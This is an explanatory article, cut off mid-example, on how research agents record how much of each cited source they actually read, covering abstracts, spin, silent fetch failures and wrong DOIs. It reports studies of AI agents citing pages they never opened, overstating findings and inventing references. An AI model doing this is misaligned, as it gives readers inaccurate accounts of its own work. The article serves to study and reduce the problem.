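# How research agents can record what they read of a source and decline to claim more

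## What a research agent sees of the sources it cites

A research agent is a language model that searches, opens sources and writes a cited report over many steps. The first ones appeared in late 2024, and OpenAI launched its own, Deep Research, in February 2025. A run typically takes 5 to 30 minutes, according to *Deep Research Agents* (Wong, Ong and colleagues, 2026), and produces a document with headings, links and references. Doctors and academics have tried these agents on literature reviews, comparisons of clinical guidelines and patient leaflets.

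When a scholar writes that a trial found something, readers assume the scholar read the trial, though scholars don't always do so. A research agent has often read only an abstract or a few lines from a search engine, and sometimes only a title. It can still write an equally confident sentence, which makes its work look like that of someone who has read the literature. The danger is misrepresentation, which means attributing to a source a statement, action or finding that it does not support, or overstating what it does support.

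Some remedies have the agent record how much of each source it obtained and claim no more than that record supports. To judge these remedies, readers need to know something about what text reaches the model during a run.

### One run, from question to report

Suppose a user asks whether tinted glasses help night-shift workers sleep. The agent turns the question into search queries, goes through the results, and uses them to plan further searches. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, describe this as a loop of planning, searching and summarizing. In this loop, an outside search engine supplies the material, and the model writes the plans and the summaries, the last of which is the report.

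Each result in Anthropic's *Web search tool* has an address, a title, the date of the page's last update and an encrypted content field. The text that comes with a result tends to be short. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) reports a median snippet length of 585 characters, or under a hundred words, for one OpenAI model.

To see more of a source than the search results show, the model has to open the page. OpenAI's *Web search* documentation lists three actions: searching, opening a page, and finding a passage within a page. The model chooses among them and may answer from the search results without opening any page.

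An agent that opens a page may not receive all of it. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* cuts off any document that exceeds a limit set by the developer. The documentation gives an example limit of 100,000 tokens (word fragments) and estimates that a research paper in a 500-kilobyte PDF takes up 125,000, so the agent would miss about a fifth of the paper at that setting. The tool also cannot read sites that assemble their text with JavaScript. A page request can also report success but return a bot check or an error notice. In *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) set out to measure how often these silent fetch failures occur.

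*Agentic World Analysis (AWA)* (Zeng, Voinov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for exploring environmental policy in which one agent searches, another reads and a third writes. The reading agent looks for each text in a local folder, then through full-text links from Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, then through the paper's DOI (its permanent identifier) if there is no paywall. If all of these fail, it uses the abstract and title. It records what it finds in a ledger of sources, evidence, claims and assumptions, and the writing agent works from that ledger. The published description of the ledger includes no entry for which route succeeded, so the writing agent might be unable to tell a claim taken from a full paper from one taken from an abstract.

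By default, answers from OpenAI's tool include inline links to addresses from the search results, so a link can lead to a page the model never opened. A separate field lists every address the model consulted, and this list is often longer than the list of citations.

### Access levels

A source's access level is how much of it the agent obtained. There are six levels, illustrated here with an invented 2024 paper by Marlow and Okafor, "Amber glasses and daytime sleep in night-shift nurses." They randomly assigned 212 nurses to amber or clear glasses. After four weeks, the amber group slept 23 minutes longer per day than the clear group. After twelve weeks, the difference had vanished, and 61 nurses had dropped out. The abstract gives only the four-week result.

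| Access level | What the agent obtained | What it holds of the invented paper |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | The whole body of the work | The gain at four weeks, its disappearance at twelve, the dropouts, the authors' own caveats |
| Partial text | Some of the body, because a length limit, a preview or a faulty extraction cut the rest | Introduction, methods and the four-week result; the text breaks off before the follow-up |
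| Abstract | The authors' summary | 212 nurses, random assignment, 23 more minutes of sleep after four weeks |
| Search snippet | The few lines that come with a search result | "…amber glasses slept 23 minutes longer per day than…", with no duration and no comparison group |
| Title and metadata | Title, authors, year, journal, identifier | The topic, and no result in either direction |
| Mention in another source | What some other work states about it | One line in a review article: tinted lenses improve sleep in shift workers |

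The levels are only roughly in order of how much of a source the agent sees. A snippet may come from the body of a paper and contain a figure that the abstract lacks. A mention in another source can be detailed, but it depends on how someone else read the original. The imaginary review, for example, replaces "nurses" with the broader "shift workers" and omits the time limit.

Partial text is the easiest level to mistake for a full reading, because the model has pages of prose and may have no sign of what is missing. In one experiment in *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a test of how well agents find papers that could inspire new research, each read stopped at 12,000 characters. For papers read as full text, the median read covered about 41 percent of the body.

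Agents that study academic literature routinely rely on abstracts. Some search for candidate papers through Semantic Scholar's programming interface, which supplies only titles and abstracts at that stage, according to *PARNESS* (2026), a description of an automated research system. *PARNESS* puts an abstract at a thirtieth to a fiftieth of the length of the paper's body. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a study of where agents' reports go wrong, warns its annotators that a sentence may rest only on the titles in the agent's list of sources.

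Human reviewers sometimes sort their sources in a similar way. In *Retrievable but Unencountered*, a review of research on library ebooks, Veenstra and Muñoz-Arias (2026) used three levels: full text, abstract and metadata only, and secondary mention. Agents need the finer scale because their tools constantly return snippets and cut-off pages.

### Three questions about a citation

A link at the end of a sentence implies that the source exists, that the agent read it, and that it supports the sentence. None of this is true of an invented source. An agent can also misstate a real paper it has read, or describe one correctly without opening it.

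Invented references are the best-known failure, but small tests from 2025 disagree about which agents produced them. Keplinger and colleagues, whose dermatology test Wong and colleagues summarize, found fake authors or titles in roughly half of the references from Google's and Perplexity's agents, but could identify about 95 percent of those from OpenAI's. In August 2025 the criminologist Andrew Wheeler reported in *Deep research and open access* that OpenAI's tool had made up most of the references in its report, and that Google's and Perplexity's tools did not do this. A less obvious failure is a DOI that leads to a real paper other than the intended one. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant that small groups can run themselves, treats this as the worst case, because the assistant reads the wrong document and quotes it accurately without triggering any warning.

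It is harder for an outsider to tell whether the agent read the source, since the finished report looks the same either way. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), an account of running many agents on research problems, includes a working rule that a search counts only if the agent retrieved and read the source. Ordinary agents fall far short of this. Singha Roy and colleagues found that OpenAI's Luna 5.6 opened 19 percent of the documents it cited and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2 percent.

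Sometimes little of a source is available to open. Wheeler checked by hand the 77 citations in one Google Gemini report on measuring stress in police officers. Of these, 39 went to peer-reviewed papers that anyone can read, 23 to reports from government bodies and think tanks, and 5 to other web pages. The remaining 10 went to papers that Wheeler counted as available only in abstract. All 10 were pages on ResearchGate, a site where academics share their work, and Wheeler assumed that Gemini had seen the abstract there but not the PDF, which takes another click to open. This is an informal count from one report, and Wheeler warns that it probably contains errors. It also covers only what was available, so it doesn't show that Gemini opened the 39 open papers.

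Agents do worst on the third question, whether the source supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models on 130 research queries and used a program to extract every claim and its link from the resulting reports. They fetched each linked page and scored each pair in three ways. The first score recorded whether the link worked. For the second, a judging model decided whether the page and the claim were on the same topic. For the third, a judging model compared the facts, numbers and dates in the claim with the page, and failed the claim if the page contradicted it, didn't include it or left it uncertain.

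Among the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 94 to 100 percent of links worked and 81 to 96 percent of pages were on topic, but only 39 to 77 percent of claims passed the fact check. GPT-5.4 is the clearest example, with one broken link in 2,159 but fewer than half of its claims supported. A reader who clicks a few links and finds relevant pages will be reassured but will learn very little about whether the claims are supported.

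The failing share is only a rough measure of misrepresentation. A claim fails if the fetched copy of the page lacks it, even if the claim is correct and the copy is just missing the relevant passage. The program also applied each citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though the citation may not have been meant to support all of them. The judge was a model, which the team calibrated by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand. But human checking also found problems in the dermatology test that Wong and colleagues describe, where more than half of the cited statements from OpenAI's agent contained at least one subtle inaccuracy or misrepresentation of the source.

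When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's pass rate on the fact check fell from 79 to 17 percent and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80 to 58, while links and relevance stayed above 92 percent. They attribute the drop to information overload. Reading less of each source would produce the same pattern, and a record of what each agent had read would help separate the two explanations. The study did not test access records or any other part of the remedy.

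Zhan and colleagues come closer to identifying the cause of errors by comparing claims with the text the agent retrieved. They call a claim a fabrication if nothing the agent retrieved supports it, and a misattribution if the cited document doesn't support it but another retrieved document does. Across six agents and 100 queries chosen because they tend to provoke errors, 10 to 15 percent of claims were fabrications and 7 to 21 percent were misattributions. The rates would presumably be lower for ordinary queries.

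Comparing claims with the retrieved text doesn't catch every error, though. If an agent has only the abstract of the nurses' trial and writes that amber glasses help nurses sleep longer, the claim matches what it retrieved but is too strong given the whole paper, because the effect was gone by week twelve. A model can also write something true about a paper it never opened, by luck or from its training. So the access level can't establish whether a claim is right, but the agent, and later the reader, can use it to see which claims nobody has had the means to check.

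### The design and its two tests

The remedy has six parts, which follow the order of a run. The nurses' trial again serves as the example.

1. Establish access. After every search or page request, the software stores an access record: the access level, and the tool result that proves it. For the trial, it stores "abstract" together with the text of the journal's landing page.
2. Seek the full text. Anything less than full text sets off fallback retrieval, a search for a readable copy elsewhere, such as a preprint or a file in a university repository.
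3. Word the claim to match. If no copy turns up, the agent writes that the abstract reports a gain of 23 minutes after four weeks.
4. Abstain. On whether the effect lasted, the agent makes no claim about this paper. *ReviewPilot* (2026), a system that extracts data for systematic reviews, applies a rule of this kind: where it has only an abstract, it leaves empty every field that the abstract doesn't settle, because silence there reveals nothing about the full paper.
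5. Check. Before the report goes out, a further pass compares each sentence about a source with the stored text, and catches the draft in which "nurses" has become "shift workers".
6. Show. The finished report carries an access label next to the citation, so that the reader knows this claim rests on an abstract.

Each of these parts has to reduce the number of times the agent misrepresents a source while keeping the report worth reading. The second requirement is needed because an agent could easily meet the first by not describing any sources.

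A strict rule about when to abstain can lower an agent's error rate but also its coverage. Suppose an agent would make 100 claims about its sources, 30 of them wrong, and the rule removes 25 wrong claims and 25 correct ones. The error rate among answers, meaning the share of the remaining claims that are wrong, drops from 30 to 10 percent. Coverage, the share of claims that the agent makes instead of abstaining, drops from 100 to 50 percent. If the agent had text that supported the 25 correct claims, removing them was unnecessary, which is called over-abstention. A reader setting a drug dose will want the strict rule, but one looking for leads may not.

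Reading the full text avoids that loss, but it costs money and the text often can't be retrieved. *Affinage* (2026), a system that summarizes what genes do, normally reads abstracts. In a trial of full papers on 100 genes, it could retrieve only about 46 percent of the papers cited. On the 76 comparable genes, full papers yielded 1,075 findings against 925 from abstracts, but the reading stage cost about 15 times as much. A judging model then preferred the full-text summary in 20 comparisons and the abstract-only summary in 24, and called the other 33 a tie. This result is discouraging for the second test but leaves the first open, because the judge rated the summaries against each other and did not count how often either kind misstated a paper.

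## What an abstract can and cannot support

An agent that has only the abstract of a paper can mislead its reader by adding a detail the abstract leaves out, such as the number of nurses who dropped out of the trial of amber glasses. It can also mislead by accurately repeating an abstract that overstates the paper's findings.

Research on abstracts, most of it from medicine, gives some idea of how common each problem is. None of it tests an agent that records how much it has read, but it does measure the gap between abstracts and articles, which determines how strict the rules for abstract-only sources have to be.

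### What abstracts leave out

*Dictyostelium* is an amoeba that biologists use to study how cells move and develop. Curators of its database, dictyBase, write short notes on individual genes and cite papers in support. Wang, Shaulsky and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism*, turned 1,656 of these notes into search queries to test how well software could find the cited paper among 20,447 abstracts. They also had a language model, Llama 3.3, compare each note with the abstract of the paper it cites. In 44 percent of the 1,857 pairs, the abstract supported the note in detail. In 35 percent it supported only the core statement, and in 21 percent it was insufficient.

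So an agent that had read only the abstracts could have fully supported fewer than half of these notes. The 35 percent with partial support are probably the most dangerous, because the abstract confirms the gist and the unsupported detail is easy to overlook. For example, the abstract of the nurses' trial supports the core of the statement that amber glasses added 23 minutes of sleep until the effect wore off, but the fact that it wore off is not in the abstract.

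These shares are rough. A model assigned the labels, and Wang and colleagues don't treat them as expert judgments. Some notes may also cite a paper that doesn't clearly support them, in which case the abstract would look insufficient when the problem is the citation. Curators also tend to record specifics, so abstracts would suffice more often for a report that needs only the gist.

Detail missing from an abstract also makes the paper harder to find. Wang and colleagues repeated the search after adding passages from the bodies of the papers. Where the abstract was insufficient, the cited paper moved up the ranking for 46.6 percent of queries and down for 8.0 percent. One note states that amoebae without the gene *gefE* are less sensitive than normal ones to a signaling substance called DIF. The cited paper's abstract doesn't mention this, and the paper ranked 54th in the search of abstracts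 but first when the full text was included.

Queries with insufficient abstracts remained hard even with full text. Wang and colleagues scored each ranking on a scale where 1 means that the cited paper always comes first. The score for these queries rose from 0.16 to 0.39, while queries with fully supportive abstracts reached 0.84. The scores measure only whether the search finds the right paper, and a model might still describe that paper badly. But they suggest that agents miss some papers they need, which access records cannot show because they cover only sources the agent has found.

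*CONSORT for Abstracts*, a 2008 checklist, lists 17 items that the abstract of a randomized medical trial should contain. Tonkic, Rudan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of Reporting in Randomized Controlled Trial Abstracts*, scored 606 abstracts of trials on diabetic foot disease and found that the median abstract had six of the 17. Bralić, Puljak and colleagues (2025), in *Completeness of reporting in abstracts of randomized controlled trials in dental medicine*, scored 400 abstracts from leading dental journals on 15 of the items.

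| What the abstract should report | Diabetic foot trials | Dental trials |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 96.7% | 98.5% |
| Conclusion | 96.7% | 100% |
| Treatments compared | 93.1% | 92.5% |
| Number of participants randomized | 58.3% | 35.3% |
| Who was blinded to the treatment | 22.4% | 7.0% |
| Harms | 18.3% | 5.5% |
| Main result, with effect size and margin of error | 14.9% | 3.8% |
| Number of participants analyzed | 7.4% | 12.5% |
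| How the researchers randomized | 3.6% | 0% |

The dental figures count only complete reporting, so they exclude, for example, a further 55 percent of abstracts that gave part of the main result. Even so, abstracts in both fields nearly always state what the researchers tested and what they concluded, but seldom include what a reader would need to judge the conclusion. Tonkic and colleagues counted 293 abstracts, almost half of their sample, that claimed a benefit without the figures to verify it. Bralić and colleagues found no improvement between 2015 and 2023.

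A low percentage in the table means that abstracts often omit the item, though the trial itself may have handled it well. This matters most for harms. About 30 percent of the 302 abstracts in *Evaluation of Reporting Quality of Glaucoma Randomized Controlled Trial Abstracts* reported adverse effects, as did 10 percent of those in *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin*. If an agent reads an abstract that doesn't mention adverse effects and writes that the treatment caused none, it makes a medical claim that the abstract doesn't support.

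Models make this kind of mistake. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) examines cases where models and people disagreed about which papers belong in a literature review. One review was about expert judgment, which the title and abstract of a paper on estimating software project effort didn't mention. The model excluded the paper, but the human raters kept it because they didn't want to lose a study that might be relevant.

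### Where abstracts and articles disagree

The statements in an abstract may be wrong. *A scoping review of comparisons between abstracts and full reports* (Li, Abbade and colleagues, 2017) gathered 17 studies that checked biomedical abstracts against the full reports. The median rate of inconsistency was 39 percent, with a range from 4 to 78 percent.

That median is a poor guide for research agents. Eleven of the 17 studies compared conference abstracts with papers that came out later, often after the researchers had recruited more patients or changed the analysis. An agent usually gets the abstract printed at the top of the finished paper. The other six studies looked at abstracts of that kind, and their results, as Li and colleagues summarize them, still vary enormously:

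- Pitkin, Branagan and Burmeister (1999) checked 264 articles in six general medical journals. Depending on the journal, between 18 and 68 percent of abstracts contained data that differed from the article or did not appear in it.
- Harris and colleagues (2002) found inconsistent or unsupported information in 13 percent of 400 abstracts from psychology journals.
- Ward and colleagues (2004) found at least one deficiency in 61 percent of 243 abstracts from pharmacy journals. They included breaches of the journals' instructions to authors, but 25 percent of the abstracts had a numerical error.
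- Lehmen and colleagues (2014) found a deficiency in 75 percent of 40 abstracts on spinal surgery. They counted the omission of relevant negative results.
- Ochodo and colleagues (2013) judged 23 percent of 126 abstracts on diagnostic tests to be overly optimistic.

The sixth, by Boutron and colleagues (2010), concerns slanted reporting, discussed below. Averaging these figures would be a mistake because much of the spread comes from what each team counted as a deficiency. They still show that factual errors in abstracts are common enough to matter. An agent with only the abstract can't notice these errors because it can't compare the abstract's numbers with those in the full paper.

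### Overstatement and spin

Even when the facts match, an abstract may state them more confidently than the article does. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) gave full articles from eight journals to GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. The model named each article's main result, then rated from 1 to 10 how strongly the author claimed it in the abstract, discussion and conclusions. Thelwall took up to 5,000 articles from each journal and dropped those without a score for all three sections, which left 14,149 articles, ranging from 193 in the humanities journal to 2,955 in the healthcare journal.

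The discussion had the lowest average score in six of the eight journals, those covering agronomy, electronics, fractal mathematics, healthcare, chemistry and sustainability. The strongest claims were sometimes in the conclusions and sometimes in the abstract, as in healthcare and chemistry. In the humanities and social science journals, the three sections scored about the same. Authors in those fields may have less confidence to tone down, since their articles had some of the lowest ratings for overall claim strength. If the pattern holds more widely, an agent that relies on abstracts will overstate scientific findings more than historical ones.

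No person rated any of the articles. Thelwall argues that this is unnecessary because models will pass the findings on to users, so their reading is what matters. That is reasonable, but the ratings can't establish that an expert would find the abstracts overconfident. The model also had the whole article when it scored the abstract, unlike an agent that has only the abstract, and Thelwall didn't ask it to write a report. The study is therefore good evidence that a model can detect a difference in tone, but only indirect evidence that agents will write too confidently as a result. It also covers just one model and one publisher.

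Medical researchers use the word spin for reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. They mostly look for it in trials that found no statistically significant effect on the primary outcome, the one the trial was designed to measure. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an example from a breast cancer trial with 400 patients. The disease progressed at a similar rate under both treatments (hazard ratio 0.92, 95 percent confidence interval 0.74 to 1.14). The abstract concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective" as treatment B, while a version rewritten to remove the spin concluded that A was not more effective than B. Failing to find a difference between two treatments does not show that they are equally good, so an agent that quoted the original conclusion word for word could still mislead a patient.

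Spin is common wherever researchers have looked for it. Boutron and colleagues found it in the conclusions of 58 percent of 72 abstracts of trials with nonsignificant primary outcomes. Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues (2025), in *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts*, found it in 35 of 66 such abstracts (53 percent) in allergy and immunology. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*, from 2026, reports spin in 25 of 71 trials of treatments for this blood cancer (35 percent). The most frequent form was optimistic wording, such as calling a nonsignificant result "encouraging". Six trials emphasized a subgroup.

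Definitions of spin vary too. *Spin in dental publications*, a review of 13 earlier studies, found rates from 30 to 86 percent. The 97 percent in the title of the robotic physiotherapy review is so high partly because the reviewers counted any failure to mention adverse events as spin.

Selective reporting can slant an abstract without exaggerated wording. *“Spin” in wound care research* includes 26 trial reports that had both significant and nonsignificant results in the main text and no clear primary outcome. Only six of their abstracts gave both kinds of result, while ten gave only significant ones and two only nonsignificant ones. In research on stem cell treatments for knee arthritis, *Analysis of P Values in the Abstract Compared With the Main Text* found that abstracts were over three times more likely than main texts to report significant P values. About a tenth of the abstracts left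 out the primary outcome.

Reading the whole paper only partly solves the problem, because an article can contain the same spin as its abstract, as Li and colleagues point out. But the full text is more likely to include the results that expose the spin. *Overstatements in abstract conclusions claiming effectiveness of interventions in psychiatry* compared the conclusions of 60 abstracts with the primary outcomes in the articles and found that 20 of the abstracts overstated the results.

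Yun and colleagues tested whether spin affects language models. They gave 22 models 30 cancer abstracts that contained spin, along with 30 versions that other researchers had rewritten without it for an earlier experiment on doctors. The models rated, from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. Spin had raised the doctors' ratings by 0.71 points, and it raised every model's ratings by more.

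The effect carried over into what the models wrote. Yun and colleagues had all 22 models summarize the abstracts in plain language, then asked three of the models to rate the treatments from the summaries alone. Ratings were 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract contained spin. When asked, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could tell the two kinds of abstract apart 97 percent of the time, yet spin still swayed the models that were best at detecting it more than it had swayed the experts. Suitable prompts did reduce the effect. The sample is small and the models are now old, so the size of the effect in current agents is uncertain.

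### Whether models do better with the whole paper

Tests give mixed results on whether an agent should always work from the full text when it can find a copy. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) drew 284 questions from 100 reviews by Cochrane, an organization that assesses evidence on medical treatments. Each question asked how an outcome under one treatment compared with the same outcome under another, and the possible answers were higher, lower, the same, uncertain effect or insufficient data. The models received the studies that the reviewers had used. The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, agreed with the reviewers 62 percent of the time.

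Polzak and colleagues then repeated the test with abstracts only. The stronger models usually did better with full text, and DeepSeek R1 gained 4.8 percent in accuracy from it. Most of the weakest models did better with only abstracts, and HuatuoGPT-o1-70B, a model trained for medicine, gained 24.8 percent.

More information can worsen the answers of a model that handles long input badly. In this test, HuatuoGPT-o1-70B could take in 16,000 tokens. Articles in the journal *eLife* average about 14,000 tokens and their abstracts 217 (Evgin, Karadeniz and Yıldız, 2026, *Abstracts or full text?*), so two articles of that length would exceed the limit. When the studies were too long for a model, the software supplied them in pieces and had the model revise its answer after each one. The model can then lose a result from an early piece, or change a correct answer because of an irrelevant passage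 in a later one. Even when everything fits, the few sentences that answer the question are surrounded by thousands of words on other matters, and weaker models often fail to use them.

Another possible explanation is that shorter input made it easier for HuatuoGPT-o1-70B to follow instructions. The test counted an answer as wrong unless it matched one of the five options exactly, and the model failed to produce a valid option over 40 percent of the time.

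In this test, accuracy generally fell as the studies got longer, except among models with more than 100 billion parameters. The results for these stronger models are more relevant to current research agents. An agent built on a frontier model should therefore lose little accuracy when it reads one long paper. Its accuracy may fall if it reads many papers in a single run, since Onweller and colleagues found that accuracy dropped when they allowed more tool calls.

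The 4.8 percent gain probably understates the value of full text. Only 114 of the 329 studies were available in full, so the models read abstracts for the other 215 in both versions of the test. Polzak and colleagues also discarded many potential questions, most often because the abstracts left out the relevant outcome or gave no clear statistics for it. The remaining questions were therefore relatively likely to be answerable from abstracts.

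The choice of task can favor abstracts even more. Evgin and colleagues had two very small models (about a billion parameters each) write summaries of biomedical papers for the general public. The models did better overall from abstracts than from the full articles, which were 26 to 65 times as long. But a summary for the public contains much the same information as an abstract. Evgin and colleagues also scored the summaries automatically, on readability, similarity to human-written summaries and consistency with the source. A detail that appears only in the body of the paper adds little to those scores.

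*Affinage* argues that its system for summarizing what genes do finds less by relying on abstracts but is no less accurate, because a check rejects any claim the abstracts don't support. The system does stay close to its sources, with only one error (0.26 percent) in a test of 388 claims. But the check compares claims with abstracts, so it would pass a claim that repeats an abstract's exaggeration. The system has some protection against this because it keeps only findings that rest on a direct experiment. A general-purpose agent that reads abstracts of medical trials would need its own safeguard.

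### What an abstract supports, claim by claim

Whether an abstract is enough depends on what the agent claims. The table below covers eight types of claim and marks whether each row rests on evidence or on judgment. The evidence comes almost entirely from medical trials, so applying it to other fields is also a judgment. Some systems turn such distinctions into fixed rules, such as a ban on describing a paper's methods based on its abstract.

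| Type of claim | What an abstract normally supports | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | What the researchers studied and which treatments they compared | Evidence: over 90 percent of abstracts stated both in the samples of Tonkic and colleagues and Bralić and colleagues |
| Headline result | That the authors report it, but not how firmly the paper establishes it | Evidence: the studies of spin and, less directly, Thelwall |
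| Effect size | The figure, if the abstract gives one, usually without its margin of error | Evidence: 15 percent of diabetic foot abstracts and 4 percent of dental ones gave the main result in full |
| Sample | Often the number of people who entered the trial, rarely the number analyzed | Evidence: the same two samples |
| Method detail | Sometimes the broad design, but rarely how the researchers randomized or who was blinded | Evidence: the same two samples |
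| Limitations | Only those it states, which are probably few | Judgment: the checklist for trial abstracts has no item for limitations, so neither team counted them |
| Subgroup results | Only those it mentions, which the authors may have picked because they look favorable | Mostly judgment: six of 71 myeloma trials emphasized a subgroup in this way |
| Absence of a finding | A negative result that it states outright; if it doesn't mention something, nothing follows | Evidence: most trial abstracts omit harms, and many omit nonsignificant results |

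## Establishing and recording what was retrieved

An agent can follow a rule about abstracts only if it knows that an abstract is all it has. The software around the model requests each page and receives a status code with the reply. A code of 200 means that the request succeeded, but it doesn't prove that the agent obtained the source, because the returned text can be a login notice, the first quarter of a report or the wrong paper.

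### Successful requests that return no article

Over three days in October 2026, Zhang requested 10,307 web addresses. Some belonged to popular websites or to sites that publish a guide for AI models. Others were made up to see how sites respond to requests for pages that don't exist. Another 4,795 were sources cited in ExpertQA, a collection of experts' questions with answers that link to web pages. Zhang requested every address with a simple program that downloads a page without running its scripts, then requested most of them again with a full browser. A language model sorted the 4,560 successful replies to the simple program into seven types.

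| Type | Example | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Content | An article, a product page, documentation | 3,575 |
| Shell | Menus and a footer around the word "Loading" | 354 |
| Error or substitute | A "not found" notice, or the homepage in place of the article | 341 |
| Challenge | A test to prove that the visitor is human | 159 |
| Block | A notice that the site doesn't serve the visitor's location | 83 |
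| Parked | A placeholder on an unused domain | 27 |
| Consent wall | A privacy notice in front of the article | 21 |

Excluding the made-up addresses, 20.9 percent of the successful replies lacked the page's main content. This share includes a few content pages where the simple program received less than half of what the browser showed. Of the sites that replied to a made-up address, 13.1 percent sent a success code, so an agent that invents a link may get a page back.

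The model that assigned the labels was somewhat too strict. When a second model reviewed 300 replies from a held-out part of the sample, the estimate for that part fell from 25.5 to 20.0 percent. Zhang also labeled 60 of the 300 by hand and at first agreed with the second model on 47 of the 57 clear cases. "About a fifth" is a reasonable summary, but the estimate is not precise to a decimal place.

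The cited sources are the closest match to what a research agent reads. Of every 100, about 52 returned a success code, but about 12 of those had no usable content, so the simple program could read roughly 40. The other 48 failed, most of them openly. About 26 blocked the program, 12 no longer existed, and the rest timed out or failed in some other way.

Academic publishers account for many of the silent failures. Among the cited sources, two-thirds of the challenge and block pages sent with a success code came from four sites: the document library Scribd and the publishers MDPI, BioMed Central and Springer. MDPI and BioMed Central publish open-access papers, which anyone can read for free in an ordinary browser.

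ExpertQA dates from 2023, so an agent that searches the web today will find fewer dead links. Age is less likely to explain the silent failures, since they were even more common (26.3 percent) among pages from the 10,000 most popular websites. But Zhang sent every request from one location, and sites block some locations more than others.

Even the figure of 40 overstates how many sources an agent could read in full. A journal's page for a paywalled paper shows little more than the abstract, but it would probably count as content here because the abstract is the main thing on it.

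Cheap checks catch most silent failures. The best combination in Zhang's tests flagged a reply in any of three cases:

- It had fewer than 930 characters of text.
- A link to a specific page had redirected to the site's homepage.
- The page resembled what the same site returned for a made-up address.

In the reviewed sample, this combination caught 86 percent of the unusable replies and wrongly flagged 5 to 6 percent of the usable ones. It caught 79 percent when Zhang left out the made-up addresses, which are easier to spot. Among the 100 cited sources, the checks would catch nine or ten of the 12 silent failures and wrongly flag about four of the 40 readable pages. This estimate uses the rates for cited sources alone, which come from only 57 replies.

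Asking a language model to judge the page worked less well. Qwen3-32B caught 57 percent of the unusable replies because it misclassified most shells as content. A text classifier trained for the task caught 91 percent but also flagged 13 percent of usable replies and 27 percent of usable cited sources as unusable.

The agent can often recover a flagged page by loading it in a full browser, though this takes a median of 19.7 seconds instead of 1.6. In Zhang's simulation, using the browser only for flagged pages yielded as much usable content as using it for every page, and took 5.8 seconds per page instead of 20.6. The share of pages that silently failed fell from 25.7 to 7.8 percent.

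Silent failures can also mislead people who check citations later. Zhang took claims that were supported by their sources in 2023 and checked them against the live pages. Treating every reply with a success code as the real page made 21.9 percent of the sources appear to have lost the supporting text. Excluding the unusable replies reduced that figure to 5.8 percent. Failed requests may also explain some of the claims that Onweller and colleagues counted as unsupported.

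### Text that goes missing on the way to the model

A model may see only part of a page even when the server sends all of it. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) tested the search tools of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on pages that they hosted themselves. They placed unguessable codes at known depths in each page and asked each service to quote them. If the answer contained a code from near the end, text from that depth had reached the model. The team could also see in their server logs how much of the page the server had sent.

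On pages of up to 512 kilobytes, xAI's tool returned every code. On pages of one and two megabytes, it returned only the codes in the first half megabyte, in every trial, although the server had sent the whole page. It missed three-quarters of the two-megabyte page and gave the user no warning. OpenAI's tool returned every code at every size, and so did Anthropic's, for which Chen and colleagues had set no length limit.

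Half a megabyte is enough for most pages, since the median homepage in the study was 158 kilobytes. The cap is more likely to affect long official reports, where the figure a reader wants may be in an appendix.

OpenAI's tool downloaded Markdown, XML, CSV and Word files but then rejected them. The rejection depended on how the server labeled the file. The tool read a two-kilobyte text labeled as HTML but rejected the identical text labeled as Markdown. It reports the rejection, so software can record it. Answers from all three services lacked text that a page adds with JavaScript.

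The tools also reuse stored copies of pages. After Chen and colleagues changed a page, OpenAI's tool kept answering from the old version for about 30 minutes, and Anthropic's and xAI's did so for a day or more. An agent could therefore describe a paper as it stood before the journal posted a correction. The tools store failures too. Anthropic's kept reporting a repaired page as broken for as long as the test ran, up to about 11 hours.

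An access record should include the time of retrieval, but not every tool provides it. Anthropic's tool returned the time, the exact text and an error code for failed requests. The tools from OpenAI, xAI and Google returned no time in these tests.

These results may not last, because vendors change their tools without notice. Anthropic's tool began to treat some stored pages differently during the study. A developer can easily repeat the test with a few long pages and some hidden codes, which is safer than relying on previously measured limits.

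### The right text from the wrong paper

None of the checks described so far catches the worst case in *MuninAI*, a DOI that leads to a real paper but the wrong one. They compare the text with itself or with what a normal page looks like, and a complete article passes both comparisons. To catch the mistake, the software has to compare the text with the work the agent meant to cite.

Models produce wrong DOIs because the format is regular and easy to imitate. *MuninAI* cites an evaluation by Rao and Callison-Burch of 931 papers that found the DOI was the least accurate field in generated bibliographies. Ordinary software that extracts DOIs from PDFs also sometimes picks one from the reference list and files the paper under a work that it merely cites.

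*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) sorted 100 fabricated citations connected with NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, by their main fault. In four, that fault was a valid identifier that belonged to an unrelated paper. One of these named five authors and a paper on few-shot learning, but its preprint number led to a paper with a different title and different authors. *CiteAudit* (2026), a test for software that verifies references, warns that such citations are hard to detect because they look complete.

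*MuninAI* describes an assistant, Munin, that guards against invented DOIs in two ways. It accepts a title wherever it accepts a DOI, so the model doesn't need to invent one. It also logs any DOI that appears neither in the user's question nor in an earlier tool result, because the model has probably made it up.

The other defense applies when Munin adds a paper to its collection. Munin looks up the paper's identifier in a registry and compares the registered title with the title in the PDF. It scores the match by dividing the number of words the titles share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. If the score is too low, Munin keeps the PDF's title and stores the conflicting one for later repair.

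The nurses' trial shows how this works and where it falls short. Its title, "Amber glasses and daytime sleep in night-shift nurses," has nine different words if "night" and "shift" count separately. Three other invented titles score as follows:

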